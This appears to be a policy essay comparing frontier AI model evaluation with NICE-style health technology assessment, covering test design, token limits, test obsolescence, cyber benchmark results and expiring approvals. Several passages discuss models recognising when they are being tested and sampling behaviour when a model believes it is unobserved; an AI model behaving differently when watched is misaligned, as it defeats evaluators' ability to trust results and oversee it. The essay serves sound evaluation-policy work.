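Because there are only a few leading AI developers, a general rule can in practice be a rule about one company. For example, when an evaluator is deciding whether to let models search the web during a test, everyone involved may know which developer's model would do worse as a result. AISI's first results from Zero Energy covered three models, all from OpenAI, and AISI hopes to test other companies' models later. The small number of developers also helps in one way, because an evaluator with enough access could run every leading model through every new version of a test. NICE could never ask manufacturers to repeat all their trials whenever it changed its methods.

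### How health agencies assess AI tools

Health agencies have met some of these difficulties in the AI tools that hospitals use to read scans or sort referrals, and have mostly responded by adding to their existing methods. NICE promotes a checklist called CHEERS-AI, which extends a 2022 standard for reporting economic studies by requiring researchers to explain how the AI learns over time, what data its developers trained it on, and whether a health worker keeps the final decision. NICE found that existing studies had poor data, authors' conflicts of interest and unclear accounts of what the AI did, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE trumpets new standard for health AI evaluations*. The checklist makes such weaknesses easier to see, but it doesn't specify how good a tool has to be.

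In *Health technology assessment framework for artificial intelligence-based technologies*, Di Bidino, Daugbjerg and colleagues (2024) examined whether the general framework for HTA still fits AI. They took 45 topics from the framework that European agencies share, added 20 from the literature on AI, and had 46 experts rate them all in two rounds. The experts judged 48 topics critical, 34 from the existing framework and 14 of the new ones, so most of the framework still applied but it wasn't enough by itself. They gave the most support to the accuracy of the AI model, and 91% of them considered bias in its data critical. Only 16 of the experts had practical experience of assessing or introducing AI health tools. The survey ended in January 2023 and the paper came out in November 2024, a delay that lends some support to the researchers' remark that AI develops faster than the methods for assessing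 it.

The AI in Health and Care Award, which spent more than £100 million between 2020 and 2024, paid independent teams to evaluate 13 AI tools in real use. According to NHS England, only two teams planned randomised trials. The rest mostly compared results before and after hospitals introduced the tool, partly because this design let companies update their software during the study.

That flexibility made the results harder to interpret. More stroke patients had clots removed after hospitals introduced one tool, but the rate may have been rising across the country anyway. Some teams therefore added a comparison with similar hospitals that didn't have the tool. In another project, the doctors who received an AI tool's analysis of chest images were not using it to treat patients, so the evaluators had to abandon their planned trial and compare the tool's output with past decisions.

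The independent teams were still useful. Some measured a different accuracy from the one the company had reported, and some found ways to improve the software. They were less able to agree on how to assess value. Although the QALY was available, they used five kinds of economic analysis because hospitals, screening programmes and NICE wanted different things.

NHS England recommends allowing at least two years for such an evaluation, including several months for staff to get used to the tool. That may be reasonable for software that reads mammograms, but Tarassenko estimates that the leading AI companies would go through six generations of models in that time.

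### Fixed procedures and changing tests

Supporters of fixed rules can point out that small choices in a test can greatly affect a model's score. In The Last Ones, AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The models were still making progress when they reached the limit. A developer that wanted a low score would have good reason to argue for a limit of 10 million. If the evaluator can change the limit for each model, outsiders can't tell whether a change was made to improve the test or to favour the developer.

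But a manual that named The Last Ones as its cyber test in April would have been badly out of date by December. If replacing the test took more than a year, as NICE's updates can, the evaluator would keep publishing scores that meant little, and developers could keep quoting them.

Each argument is right about a different part of the work. NICE's manual sets out how NICE will judge the evidence, not which trials manufacturers should run. An AI manual could likewise fix how many attempts a model gets, how much computing power it can use, whether testers switch off safeguards, and who decides that a test is no longer useful. The tests themselves could then change as often as necessary. Li and colleagues would add a measure of how easily models recognise each test as a test, published beside the results.

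Some AI tests are already rebuilt with recent material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, but 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Flaws from one quarter may be harder to exploit than those from another, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a weaker model. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running some older models on each new version, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

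Evaluators need more realistic material because models can tell when they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a fixed procedure in which OpenAI takes recent conversations with real users, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them. The conversations look real because they come mostly from actual use. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such data, because users' conversations are private. A developer could run the procedure on its own computers while an evaluator chose the sample and checked the scoring.

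This wouldn't replace tests designed to find new dangers. The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo wants evaluators to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling random conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. This is a serious limit for catastrophic risks, because past conversations may not include any attempt at the attacks evaluators most want to prevent.

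### Approvals that expire

Another compromise is to approve a product for now and review it later. NICE's programme for devices, diagnostics and digital tools has one route for promising products that still need more evidence and another for products the NHS already uses. A government could clear a particular version of an AI model, with specified safeguards, for a set period.

Conditional clearance suits harms that build up gradually, such as users becoming too dependent on a chatbot, because the evaluator has time to notice them. It is much less suitable if the first serious failure could kill many people. It also works badly for models that anyone can download, since a developer can't recall the copies.

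In AISI's cyber tests, models went from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to always beating a hardened one in eight months, so a yearly review could have missed the whole change. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports would do better, but repeating the main tests whenever a developer substantially changes a model or gives it new tools would be safer still. Running the tests need not be expensive. A dozen attempts at Zero Energy, at $168 each, cost about $2,000. Building new tests costs more, especially because so few people are qualified to do it.

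When NICE introduced new methods for devices and diagnostics in July 2025, it sensibly continued guidance already in development under the old manual, according to its *Update information*. An AI evaluator could give developers the same protection by finishing each assessment under the procedures in force when it began. It should still be free to replace a test that another model has just made obsolete, provided it publishes the reason.

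The evaluator could also decide in advance when to retire a test, for example once any model passes nine attempts in ten. The Zero Energy test took five months to build and models beat it the first time it was used, so the evaluator would need to prepare several harder tests at once. Irregular groups its challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra left 140 of the 226 unsolved, so Irregular has some room to measure the next model.
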